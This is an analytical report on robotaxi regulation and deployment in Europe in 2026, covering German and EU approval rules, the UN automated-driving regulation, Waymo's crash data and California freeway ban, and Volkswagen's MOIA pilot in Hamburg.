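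If nobody answers, the car must still be able to put itself into what the law calls the minimal-risk state. It stops in the safest place it can find and switches on its hazard lights, either automatically or on the supervisor's instruction. The car's ability to do this by itself keeps the German arrangement within SAE's definition of Level 4.

Even with the KBA's approval and an approved area, the company needs a licence to charge fares. Germany's separate passenger transport law requires this of anyone who carries people commercially, and local offices issue the licences for taxis and hire cars. A city can also influence a service by paying for it, as Hamburg does with Hochbahn's driverless project, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Robotaxis* (2026).

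### Does someone have to sit behind the wheel?

In the July Euronews article, Lahiri wrote that European and German rules require trained safety monitors "to stay behind the wheel during public tests". This is nearly right for tests in Germany. The KBA can grant test permits for systems still in development, and the Road Traffic Act then requires someone on site to supervise them constantly. The Hamburg vans fit this description because MOIA was still testing them.

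The rule doesn't apply to approved operation. In 2026 the Bundestag's research service wrote that Level 4 vehicles may drive in an individually approved operating area, and that the KBA can separately grant a broader test permit. Once a company has approval for both the vehicle and the area, its supervisor can move to a control centre.

Lahiri also argued that the monitors make it highly unlikely that Volkswagen will get fully driverless commercial certification before 2027. The date may be right, but the delay comes from building a safety case that the KBA will accept, not from the monitors. A company can test with a person on board while it prepares its application.

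EU countries set their own rules for test permits, and no general EU rule requires a monitor in every car. EU type-approval law has allowed makers to put driverless vehicles on the market since 2022, as the Commission noted in its March regulation. In June, AFP mistakenly reported that a general European rule required a safety driver in Zagreb. Passengers there began riding with nobody in the driver's seat in September, under Croatian rules and without the EU repealing anything to allow it.

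### What did transport ministers sign in June?

A company that tests robotaxis in Strasbourg and wants to continue across the Rhine into Kehl needs permission from both France and Germany. On 8 June 2026, ministers from 18 member states signed a declaration that might eventually make this easier. The European Commission lists the signatories in *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026). In *17 EU member states eye 'cross-border' autonomous driving tests* (2026), electrive counted 17 and reported that Germany, France and Luxembourg had written the draft.

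The declaration is non-binding. The ministers signed it alongside a meeting of the Council of the European Union, so it is not a Council decision. It doesn't create a European test permit or cancel any national one.

The Council of the European Union's *EU Large-Scale Cross-Border Testbed initiative for autonomous vehicles* (2026), an information note for the meeting, sets out the next steps. One group will seek common principles and minimum criteria for access to the test areas, and will "strive for mutual recognition of approvals". Another will bring together national governments, cities, regions and the Commission to plan actual services. The EU has set aside €20 million for digital infrastructure as a first step.

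Recognition of approvals would be the most valuable part for a company like Wayve, but so far it is only an aim. The Council note emphasises public transport and freight and doesn't mention robotaxis. France, Germany, Croatia and Luxembourg signed, which covers most of the places in the EU where companies had announced robotaxi plans by the summer. Spain did not sign, although Uber and WeRide plan a test in Madrid.

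By 5 October, the June declaration had not yet given companies a new permit, and the UN's new rules for automated driving had not taken effect. *Autonomes Fahren in Europa*, published that day by the German trade magazine Autohaus, suggested a bigger legal change. It said that two new initiatives were taking self-driving in Europe to a new level and that robotaxis were coming.

### What do the UN's rules change?

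On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva that writes vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Their requirements resemble the EU's. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists an audited safety management system, credible tests, evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, monitoring after sale and a device that records safety data. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

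The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer whose vehicle is approved in one can sell it in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, doesn't provide for mutual recognition, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report published by CTV News.

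Britain belongs to the 1958 agreement, so a British approval of a car with Wayve's software could count in France or Germany even though Britain has left the EU. An American or Chinese approval would not count there. Waymo and Pony.ai would need an approval from a country in the 1958 group, which any company can apply for.

UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that prepared them, told AFP they would take effect in January 2027. January is more plausible for the rules under the treaty with mutual recognition, because that treaty gives governments six months to object.

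GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations, lists the new regulation as number 185, covering vehicles from small four-wheelers to buses and heavy lorries. At the same meeting, the forum amended about 90 existing regulations to work for automated vehicles too, including ones without a steering wheel or pedals. These amendments could be as useful for robotaxis as the new regulation. The EU had created its small series partly because the older rules did not fit such vehicles.

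Judging by valet parking, however, the Commission will still have to set or adopt the technical requirements and add robotaxis to the list for unlimited production before the EU's limit ends. The European Parliament is also considering a package to simplify type approval, partly because of automated driving (European Parliament's *Simplification of technical requirements and testing procedures for motor vehicles*). The UN rules cover only the vehicle, so a company with a UN approval still has to obtain an operating area and a passenger licence wherever it wants to operate.

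### Is Europe too cautious or too divided?

Companies mainly complain that they have to repeat the same work. AUMOVIO, a German car-parts supplier, lobbies for countries to recognise one another's test permits and for approval in large series, according to its entry in the German lobbying register, *Weiterentwicklung des Rechtsrahmens beim Automatisierten und Autonomen Fahren* (2025). Sascha Meyer, MOIA's chief executive, told the St. Gallen researchers that Europe needs a clear EU framework. The Commission largely agrees, and Séjourné named national traffic rules and cross-border services as the barriers to putting large numbers of automated vehicles on EU roads.

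Even within Germany, companies find the procedure hard to use for a growing service. Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association, complains in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that adding neighbouring streets can amount to a new approval, with changes to all the documents. It wants a shorter procedure where the type of service and the safety concept stay the same. That is reasonable for another residential street with the same speed limit, but less reasonable for a street with trams if the car has never shared a road with one. Someone would still have to decide which streets qualified for the shorter procedure.

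Bitkom also wants companies, as well as individuals, to be allowed to serve as technical supervisors. A control centre with dozens of cars works in shifts and divides up the tasks, so a rule designed for one person suits it badly. But when the supervisor is a named individual, investigators know whom to ask after a crash. If a company took over the role, the law would have to require a record of who approved each manoeuvre.

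Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick expects the UN rules to reduce duplication. In the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), he said common requirements would help prevent fragmented approaches, and he welcomed the fact that they do not favour any technology. That neutrality would help Wayve, which uses a single neural network to drive.

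With mutual recognition, though, if one authority overlooks a fault, every country that relies on its certificate admits vehicles with that fault. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, raised a similar worry in April about Tesla's driver assistance. It objected that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving across the EU based on a single national decision. Tesla's system still needs an attentive driver, so the case isn't directly comparable. A mistake by the approving authority would matter more with nobody at the wheel.

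The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, supports the UN rules but shares some of this caution. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, called them the beginning of a changing set of rules "rather than the definitive validation of this technology". Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party, told AFP that bringing in all the big countries had not weakened the safety requirements. Both can be right, because the requirements may be strict and still omit something that regulators discover only from the first large fleets.

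The limit of 1,500 offers some protection while they learn, because it restricts how many identical cars can have an undiscovered fault. Waymo's construction-zone recall in the United States covered 3,871 vehicles, more than the EU would allow for one type in two years. When the Commission was drafting the limit, Bitkom objected in *Small Series Limitation for Automated Vehicles* that it would hamper innovation and keep companies from gaining valuable experience.

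The point about experience is weaker than it sounds. If 1,500 cars each drove 100 miles a day for a year, they would cover

1,500 × 100 × 365 = 54.75 million miles.

By the same method as for Wayve's 15 cars in London, a year without a serious crash would put the 95% upper bound on the serious-crash rate at 3.0 / 54.75 ≈ 0.055 per million miles, or one in about 18 million miles. That result would be very useful to a regulator. The limit would still keep the cars expensive, which is a good reason to lift it once such evidence exists. The limit was not what held companies back in the summer of 2026, when the services in Zagreb and Hamburg each had at most about ten cars.

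## How strong is Waymo's position in Europe?

Waymo has driven hundreds of millions of miles without a human driver, all of them in the United States. By late November 2026, it had not yet carried a paying passenger in Europe. Its position there depends on how far British and German authorities accept evidence from the United States. In November, those authorities learned that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

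### A large service in America

At the end of October, Waymo carried passengers in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as next, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, it reported more than 400,000 rides a week. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives newer figures from California's regulator, which cover only that state. They show 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, so the national total was probably well above 400,000 a week by then. The spring recall covered 3,871 vehicles, which is a fair guide to the size of the fleet at the time.

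Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in the five areas it analyses for safety. It had passed 300 million by late October, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). The cars still need occasional human help. In California, remote staff assisted them 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times per 100 rides.

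Waymo can afford to wait for European permits. It raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Outsiders can't tell how close it is to breaking even, because Alphabet reports Waymo and other ventures as one segment, which lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter.

### London: tests but no passengers

In October 2025, Waymo said it intended to offer rides in London with no human behind the wheel in 2026. It planned a passenger pilot for April and a commercial service for September, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026). Instead, self-driving tests began on 14 April, and every test since has had a specialist or safety driver on board. In late November, Waymo still said on its British website that it was not yet offering commercial rides.

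On 24 September Waymo confirmed that, unlike Wayve, it would use the APS route, and gave no launch date, FutureSearch reports. The choice makes sense for a company whose selling point is a car with no driver, but Waymo can't carry passengers under APS until the Vehicle Certification Agency has listed its car.

On 21 October, TfL said that no company's vehicle had reached the list and that nobody had asked for its consent. On 6 November, the DVSA would not confirm that it had an application from Waymo. The transport secretary met Waymo on 20 November to discuss trials, which suggests some goodwill at a senior level of government. Five days later, a transport minister said the authorities would not simply accept companies' safety assurances, given how complex London's roads are.

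With one month of 2026 left, Waymo was almost certain to miss its target. FutureSearch assumes the listing and the permit will both arrive by September 2027. Waymo would then be well behind Wayve in carrying London passengers, though possibly still ahead in carrying them without a driver.

Waymo's first engineering centres outside the United States were in London and Oxford, and the company says their work includes the simulation it uses to test its software.

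### Munich: a plan for late 2027

Waymo announced its Munich plan on 25 August 2026 (Euronews, 26 August 2026). It planned to start mapping within weeks and aims to open to the public towards the end of 2027, according to The Next Web's *Waymo is coming to Munich, with commercial service targeted for late 2027* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027* reported that Waymo was still seeking permits from local, state and federal officials.

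Waymo does not appear to have said which vehicle it will use in Munich or who will run the fleet. Road to Autonomy's *Waymo's German Expansion Started Months Before Anyone Noticed* suggests the operator will be Transdev, a transport company that runs Waymo fleets in several American cities. This is only a reasonable guess, because the evidence is a job advertisement for someone to manage self-driving operations in Munich. The only partner Waymo has named is Allianz Partners, which will help with insurance, claims and safety research in both London and Munich.

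Waymo's German subsidiary entered the Munich commercial register on 15 June. Its charter allows it to run a ride-hailing service itself or to support services run by others, so Waymo can still either compete with European operators or supply them. Waymo has also announced that it is preparing for a service in Madrid.

Waymo and Uber compete in London, but in the United States Waymo has supplied cars to Uber's app since 2023. By late June, Uber stated on its website that autonomous rides were not yet available in Phoenix, where customers could previously get a Waymo. Road to Autonomy took this as a sign that the partnership was ending.

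### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo's best argument for a European permit is its crash record. The comparison behind that record starts with the number of Waymo vehicles in crashes, divided by the miles they drove without a human driver. American law requires Waymo to report every crash in which an airbag inflates or someone alleges an injury, and the federal regulator can investigate if reports look incomplete.

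The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Researchers then adjust it to match where Waymo drives. If Waymo does most of its San Francisco driving in the dense centre, where people crash more often, crashes in the centre count for more.

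The researchers also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo's rate measures how often one of its vehicles crashes, so comparing it with the number of human crashes per mile would make human drivers look up to twice as safe as they are.

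Many minor crashes never reach the police. To allow for this, Waymo raises the human injury rate using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
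| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag inflating in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| An airbag inflating in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

A serious injury is one that the police report describes as incapacitating, whether the victim was in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver ran into a Waymo.

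The improvement varies widely by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against a benchmark of 404 for the same distance. They had 7 with pedestrians, against 93, and 9 with cyclists, against 65. Front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below the benchmark, at 88 against 169, perhaps because a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

### How certain are the results?

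The injury result is based on many crashes. An 82% reduction, or 841 fewer crashes, implies that Waymo had about 183, compared with 1,024 for human drivers. Allowing for random variation in a count of 183, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. The estimate of unreported crashes adds some uncertainty because it is national, and people in San Francisco may report crashes more or less often than people elsewhere.

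The serious-injury result rests on very few. Waymo's figures of 95% and 55 fewer crashes imply about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. For a count of 3, the usual 95% range for rare events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from

1 − 8.8/58 ≈ 85% to 1 − 0.6/58 ≈ 99%.

Even the bottom of that range is a very large improvement, but the count could still rise because Waymo leaves a case out of this category until it has the police report. Waymo also says its cars have not driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths.

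Waymo's researchers have published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal. They reported results covering 7.1 million miles in 2024 and 56.7 million in 2025. The newer figures use the same method. Anyone can download the crash list, the mileage and the benchmark data and repeat the calculation. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, has praised Waymo for making that possible.

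Insurance claims offer a partial check because they don't depend on what the police record. Waymo also took part in this research, working with the reinsurer Swiss Re. They compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent models with modern safety equipment.

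*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless cars with that of human drivers. This method doesn't need mileage figures, but without them it can't show how often the cars crash. If junction crashes have fallen by more than other types, though, they should make up a smaller share of the total, and the paper finds that its results are consistent with Waymo's.

### Is it 13 times fewer serious accidents?

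In June, Waymo's product director, Saswat Panigrahi, told a festival in London that the company's cars have 13 times fewer serious accidents than human drivers, The Star reported. This matches the data Waymo had published for its first 170 million miles, which showed 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries, or 12.5 times fewer.

The figure was soon out of date. On 24 June, Waymo (2026) reported a reduction of 94%, or nearly 17-fold, over 220 million miles. By September, the reduction was 95%, or 20-fold, over 271 million miles.

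The three percentages could reflect rapid improvement, but they are also what one would expect if the number of serious crashes had stayed at about three while the mileage grew. If so, Waymo drove another 100 million miles with hardly any serious crashes, which is impressive. But with so few crashes, the multiple is very imprecise. A fourth crash would cut it from about 19 to 14.5, and the 95% range runs from about 7 to more than 90.

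Panigrahi's claim therefore fairly described the data, if "serious accidents" means crashes that badly hurt or kill someone and the claim is limited to ordinary streets in a few American cities.

### Would the results carry over?

Waymo's percentage reduction in serious-injury crashes depends on how often local people crash as well as on its own record. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in San Francisco have these crashes almost four times as often as those in Phoenix, so the same robotaxi would look better in San Francisco. If London's drivers had half the Phoenix rate, or 0.05 serious-injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo kept its present rate of 0.011, the reduction would be 78%. That is still large, but it is a factor of about 4.5, well short of 20.

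Waymo might also crash more often in London than in Phoenix. Kaity Fischer of Wayve told AFP that London has ten times as many vulnerable road users as San Francisco. She works for a competitor, but the difference is real enough, and Waymo's software must also handle driving on the left. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars have so far driven only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped. Waymo will map London and Munich too, so this is a smaller obstacle to applying its data to a new city than it would be for Wayve.

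Munich gets snow, but none of the five areas in the analysis gets much, as Waymo acknowledges. Denver, where Waymo opened to the public in September, should provide some evidence over the winter, though one winter in one city won't produce enough crashes to establish how safely Waymo drives in snow.

British law requires a comparison with a careful and competent driver rather than the average one. Waymo would like to make that comparison but says nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel, so their crash rate is unknown. It also says the crash data are not meant to establish whether the system is safe enough. Waymo makes that judgement before each release, using tests and a safety case, and the British authorities will have to examine both.

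Empty cars can explain only a small part of Waymo's lower injury rate. Many of its miles are driven with no passenger (41% in California in the second quarter and 48% in the third), so there is often nobody inside who could be injured. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off the Waymo's own airbags were 95% rarer.

James Gibson, executive director of Road Safety GB, said in Waymo's 2025 announcement that its cars had performed far more safely than human drivers, and he recommended introducing them in a "progressive yet measured way".

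### Roadworks and the freeway halt

Waymo's crash figures leave out freeways, where its software has had its most public problems. After the construction-zone incidents that led to its spring recall, Waymo halted freeway rides and updated the software to recognise construction zones better. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars there, also imposed a restriction. Waymo began to resume freeway rides at the end of July.

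The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

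On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It said the cars had kept entering work zones, where people and equipment are present, after the earlier restriction and fixes, and called this an imminent hazard to public safety. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reported that the order became public on 17 November. Waymo also paused its freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

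Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions and that these were "largely isolated incidents". The second claim is hard to accept, because Waymo's cars had driven into closed roadworks in April, May and November, and the November incident came after an update meant to prevent this.

To return, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of 18 November the agency had set no timetable. Waymo was still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, and its service on ordinary streets continued.

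Waymo will probably lose some business because of the halt. During the first halt, its California rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, before reaching a record in September. Its safety record was improving on other measures. Collisions in California, counting even the lightest contact, fell from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, although the cars drove 18% more miles.

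A robotaxi fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeatedly do something dangerous, because a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone isn't counted in the crash figures, even if it passes a metre from a road worker. This is also true on ordinary streets, so a regulator in London, which has many roadworks, would need to know how often Waymo's cars enter closed areas as well as how often they crash.

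The November incidents also matter because, before approving a car, European authorities examine how well the company corrects known faults. Waymo will have to explain why it put its cars back on the freeway in July with a repair that failed.

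## What is Volkswagen doing in Hamburg and beyond?

Since July 2026, Volkswagen has carried Hamburg residents in self-driving vans for free, with a safety operator in every van. It hopes to get approval in 2027 to run them without one. Unlike Waymo, Volkswagen has no record of driverless operation to show a regulator, but it has a factory that already builds the vans, and Hamburg wants them on its streets.

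### Who builds, who drives and who sells

Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, the group's van division, builds the ID. Buzz AD (autonomous driving) in Hanover. The van is a longer, taller version of the ordinary electric ID. Buzz. According to MOIA's *Europe’s first industrially produced roboshuttle with Mobileye technology enters pre-series production* (2026), it passes through the same stages as every other ID. Buzz and then takes an extra loop, where workers add a roof module full of sensors and a powerful computer on the front passenger side. Finally, they calibrate the sensors. This has to be precise, because a camera that points one degree off would misplace a pedestrian 50 metres away by nearly a metre.

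Volkswagen began pre-series production in March 2026 and planned to build about 500 vans by the end of the year for projects in Europe and the United States. In September, series production was still due to follow in 2027, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026).

Mobileye supplies the driving system. MOIA combines it with the van, its own fleet software and training for the operator's staff, and sells the package to transit companies and private operators. The software assigns vans to riders, monitors safety and answers passengers' questions automatically. Under the plan Hetzner (2025) described in *Why Volkswagen is convinced Waymo and Tesla are vulnerable*, customers would only have to put their own logo on the van and the app. MOIA knows the operator's side of the business from its own shared-ride service in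 Hamburg.

### The van's sensors and driving system

electrive's *Fully autonomous ID. Buzz AD from VW subsidiary Moia is now ready* (2025) counts 27 sensors: 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars. Waymo's newest equipment has the same number of cameras but fewer than half as many lidars, and Wayve's London cars have no lidar at all. The van also has backup braking, steering and power supplies, and room for four passengers, according to MOIA's *Autonomous ridepooling*.

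Mobileye has long advocated splitting the sensors into two channels, a design it calls True Redundancy. One channel builds a picture of the surroundings from the cameras alone, and the other from lidar and radar alone. If the cameras lose a cyclist in low sun, the second channel should still detect them and the van should still brake. Mobileye also checks planned manoeuvres against a set of formulas for safe distances, which is similar to Waymo's separate checking layer.

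Suppose each channel missed a dangerous object once in 10,000 hours and the misses had nothing to do with each other. Both would then fail in the same hour only once in

10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million hours.

Mobileye could feasibly test each channel for tens of thousands of hours and infer a failure rate for the pair that no test fleet could measure directly. The weak point is the assumption that the channels' misses are unrelated, since heavy snow can impair cameras and lidar together. If one camera miss in a hundred coincided with a miss by the other channel, the pair would fail once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as if the misses were unrelated. Engineers need long tests of the complete van to find out how often both channels miss at once.

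Volkswagen can spread some of the cost over other vehicles. Mobileye was working on four programmes with the group in 2025, all using the same core technology, similar cameras and the same type of chip, according to SAE Media's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs starting service next year* (2025).

### How a ride works in Hamburg

Residents register, and MOIA selects who may ride. Those selected book in its app and walk to a virtual stop, a pick-up point that exists only on the map. Passengers heading the same way share a van. MOIA's *Autonomous Mobility in Hamburg* (2026) reports that staff and selected participants had been taking test rides since 2025, and that the new phase covers the whole trip, including how easily people can book and how well the vans fit in with other transport.

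At launch, the vans served parts of the Winterhude, Barmbek and Wandsbek districts. The Next Web reported that the area was about four square miles and that MOIA planned to extend it to about 14. Several thousand people had already joined the waiting list.

The pilot is part of ALIKE, a publicly funded project led by Hochbahn, which runs Hamburg's underground and many of its buses. The partners want the vans to complement those services. In July MOIA said passengers would soon be able to book rides in hvv switch, Hamburg's public transport app.

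MOIA operates its own vans in the project, and its software combines them with Hochbahn's vehicles into a single service, according to MOIA's *Operating area for autonomous driving*. Hochbahn is testing shuttles from another manufacturer, HOLON, which carry up to 15 people and are fully accessible. Their top speed is 60 km/h, according to Hochbahn. Mobileye supplies the sensors and driving software for both vehicles, according to the University of St. Gallen report, so a serious fault in that software could stop the whole project even though it uses two different vehicles.

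### What had the pilot achieved by December?

More than 1,000 Hamburg residents could book the vans by 3 December, according to Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*. The ALIKE project began in October 2023 with a budget of €52 million, half of it from the federal government. It was due to end in October 2026, but the partners have extended it to the end of June 2027. MOIA and Hochbahn are each testing ten vehicles, all with safety drivers. Hochbahn's employees may start riding in its shuttles in January 2027, and selected passengers will follow.

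A MOIA spokesperson told the station that the tests were going to plan and kept producing useful findings, but MOIA doesn't appear to have published any figures from them. The 1,000 residents are people who are allowed to book, so readers can infer little from that number about how many rides the vans have given, and nothing about how often a safety driver had to take over. Wayve hasn't published these figures for London either, so nobody outside the companies can say which of the two systems drives better.

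The extension of ALIKE could also delay Hamburg's first driverless ride, because Hochbahn promised a safety driver on board "at all times throughout the project period". If the partners keep that promise, no passenger will ride in an ALIKE van without a safety driver before July 2027.

By then MOIA may have competitors in its home market. For years Hamburg relied mainly on its own shuttles, but its transport authority invited eight providers to a meeting on 4 November to discuss who may run driverless taxis in the city, and on what conditions. NAHVERKEHR HAMBURG's *Treffen mit Robotaxi-Anbietern* called the step remarkable.

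### Los Angeles, Orlando, Oslo and Berlin

Volkswagen announced its partnership with Uber in April 2025. That June, Hetzner reported that Uber would receive about 500 vans for use in Los Angeles, with the first due in 2026. Road tests there began in April 2026 with about ten vans. According to AutoTechInsight, the partners intended to expand to more than 100 vans and open a service by late 2026, and planned driverless rides in more American cities after 2027. In mid-November, Stumpf's *The VW ID. Buzz Is Getting A New Job As A Robotaxi* still described the Los Angeles vans as in testing.

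MOIA's partner in Orlando is Beep, and the two have discussed a fleet of up to 5,000 vehicles over ten years. MOIA expected to start a shuttle service there by the end of September. A month after that date, the vans were driving on a closed track, according to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Q3 FY2026 Revenue Edges Down 2% YoY to $492 Million* (2026).

Gasgoo also reported that Mobileye had received approval for public deployment in Norway, where MOIA has announced plans for Oslo. It is unclear whether this approval allows rides without a safety driver.

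Volkswagen also plans a service in Berlin with BVG, the city's transit company. EVMagz reported that selected passengers would ride free between about 80 stops in the west and north-west from early 2026. The vans would run on weekdays from nine to four, avoiding most of the rush hour and, outside winter, most of the dark. The rides seem not to have started on time, since The Next Web in July described the Hamburg service as the first of its kind in Europe from a major European carmaker.

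| Place | Partner | Plan | Stage in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | Hochbahn | Passenger pilot, extended to June 2027 | Free supervised rides; more than 1,000 people may book |
| Los Angeles | Uber | Service by late 2026 | Road tests |
| Orlando | Beep | Service by end of September 2026 | Closed-track tests |
| Oslo | None named | Expansion announced | Approval for public deployment in Norway |
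| Berlin | BVG | Passenger trials from early 2026 | No public rides reported |

In January 2026, Volkswagen said it wanted commercial robotaxi services in six cities by the end of 2027 and more than 100,000 self-driving vehicles by the end of 2033, according to Mobileye. With one year left to meet the first target, Volkswagen had a public pilot in one city and no commercial service.

### When could the safety driver leave?

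MOIA is aiming for European approval of fully driverless vans in 2027. That matches Lahiri's forecast that approval before then was highly unlikely because of the rules on safety monitors.

Volkswagen first needs the KBA's approval of the van and its driving system. In 2025 DW reported that Germany had not yet approved any Level 4 system. The KBA does not appear to have announced a decision on the ID. Buzz AD by early December 2026.

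Delays in the United States are a reason to treat the 2027 date with caution. Mobileye (2025) reported in October that fully driverless use there was on schedule for 2026. Twelve months later, the vans in Los Angeles were still in testing and the ones in Orlando had not left the track. European approval might go better because the van will be more mature when the KBA examines it, but Volkswagen would have to begin fully driverless use in Germany within a year, having failed to do so in the United States the year before.

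Approval would also expose the fleet target to the EU's small-series limit. If the vans were all of one type and the limit stayed in force, Volkswagen could register at most

7 years × 1,500 = 10,500 vans

in the EU from 2027 through 2033. It would have to find customers elsewhere for almost 90% of the 100,000.

### Mobileye is becoming a competitor

In June 2026 Mobileye announced that it would launch its own robotaxi business in an American city in 2027. The business will use the same driving system as the ID. Buzz AD and an app from Moovit, Mobileye's trip-planning subsidiary. Mobileye promised to keep supporting its existing customers.

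Mobileye's co-founder and chief executive, Amnon Shashua, gave analysts the reasons in the company's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). He said that confidence in the technology had grown, demand for robotaxis was strong and vehicles ready for Level 4 were becoming available. He also expected that working outside a carmaker would let Mobileye validate its system and update its software faster.

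For Volkswagen this is partly good news. A supplier that puts its own money into a driverless fleet has more at stake in the software, and it can use faults found in its own cars to fix Volkswagen's. But Mobileye will also have two sets of vehicles to look after, and if a problem appeared in both just before Mobileye's own launch, Volkswagen might have to wait for engineers. The two companies could also compete for the same cities or for places on the same booking platforms, since Mobileye may put its cars on other companies' networks or sell them to operators, which is MOIA's business too. Shashua plans to step down once Mobileye finds a successor, so whoever settles these conflicts may be new to the partnership.

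### Volkswagen and Stellantis compared

Volkswagen has committed much more to robotaxis than Stellantis has. It has developed a van specifically for driverless service, started building it and carried passengers in it, and it owns the company that sells the service. Stellantis would rely on Uber or Bolt to offer the rides, and it does not appear to have carried members of the public in a robotaxi yet.

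The main advantage of Volkswagen's approach is practical experience, which a carmaker can't get by signing a memorandum. MOIA is finding out how people behave at virtual stops, how control room staff handle a van that hesitates and what a transit company wants from a supplier. Volkswagen is also learning to fit and calibrate 27 sensors on a production line. When it applies for approval, it can show the KBA a finished vehicle and months of driving in Hamburg. Before Stellantis and Wayve could apply, they would have to agree on the vehicle.

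Public transit companies are also attractive customers because they already have passengers and political support. Sascha Meyer, MOIA's chief executive, told Hetzner in 2025 that cities would accept a partner more readily than a competitor to their buses. He conceded that Waymo was ahead but didn't expect one company to take the whole market. However, city partnerships move only as fast as public budgets and research projects. ALIKE has been running for more than three years and has ten MOIA vans.

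Volkswagen is paying for all this before it knows whether the system will win approval. Hetzner reported that by mid-2025 the company had approved production of at least 10,000 robotaxis. If approval slips by two years, Volkswagen will have a factory loop, a mobility company and perhaps hundreds of pre-series vans, with very little fare income. Stellantis would lose much less from a delay because it has promised much less and can sell its vans and small cars to other buyers.

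Stellantis also has more choice of software. It has plans with Wayve, Pony.ai and Nvidia, and can drop a partner whose system fails. But each system must work with the vehicle's brakes, steering and sensors, and each combination needs its own safety case, so three partners could triple the work without adding any taxis. And if Uber and Bolt control the relationship with riders while Wayve or Pony.ai controls the driving software, Stellantis may be left selling vans at an ordinary van-maker's margin. Volkswagen can hope to earn money from software and services for as long as a van is in use.

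Stellantis is also spreading its risk in driver assistance. From 2027 Mobileye will supply it with a system for hands-free motorway driving. Shashua told analysts that Mobileye had won the high-volume programme, while a later, smaller and riskier one had gone to other suppliers. He didn't name them, but the description fits Wayve's system for 2028. Shashua has an obvious interest in portraying a competitor's contract as an experiment. Even so, it makes sense for a carmaker to try a new supplier first where failure would do the least damage.

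The contrast between the carmakers may shrink, because outside developers want Volkswagen's van too. Stumpf reported that on 12 November May Mobility, an American robotaxi developer, announced that it would fit the ID. Buzz with its own driving system and put 10,000 on the road by 2031. Volkswagen would then be supplying vehicles for another company's software, much as Stellantis hopes to do. This would also give Volkswagen some protection if Mobileye's system fell short, but not soon, because May plans to begin road tests in early 2027 and deliver its first vans by 2028. That is after the year MOIA wants to be driving without anyone at the wheel.

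## What do Wuhan's driverless taxis show?

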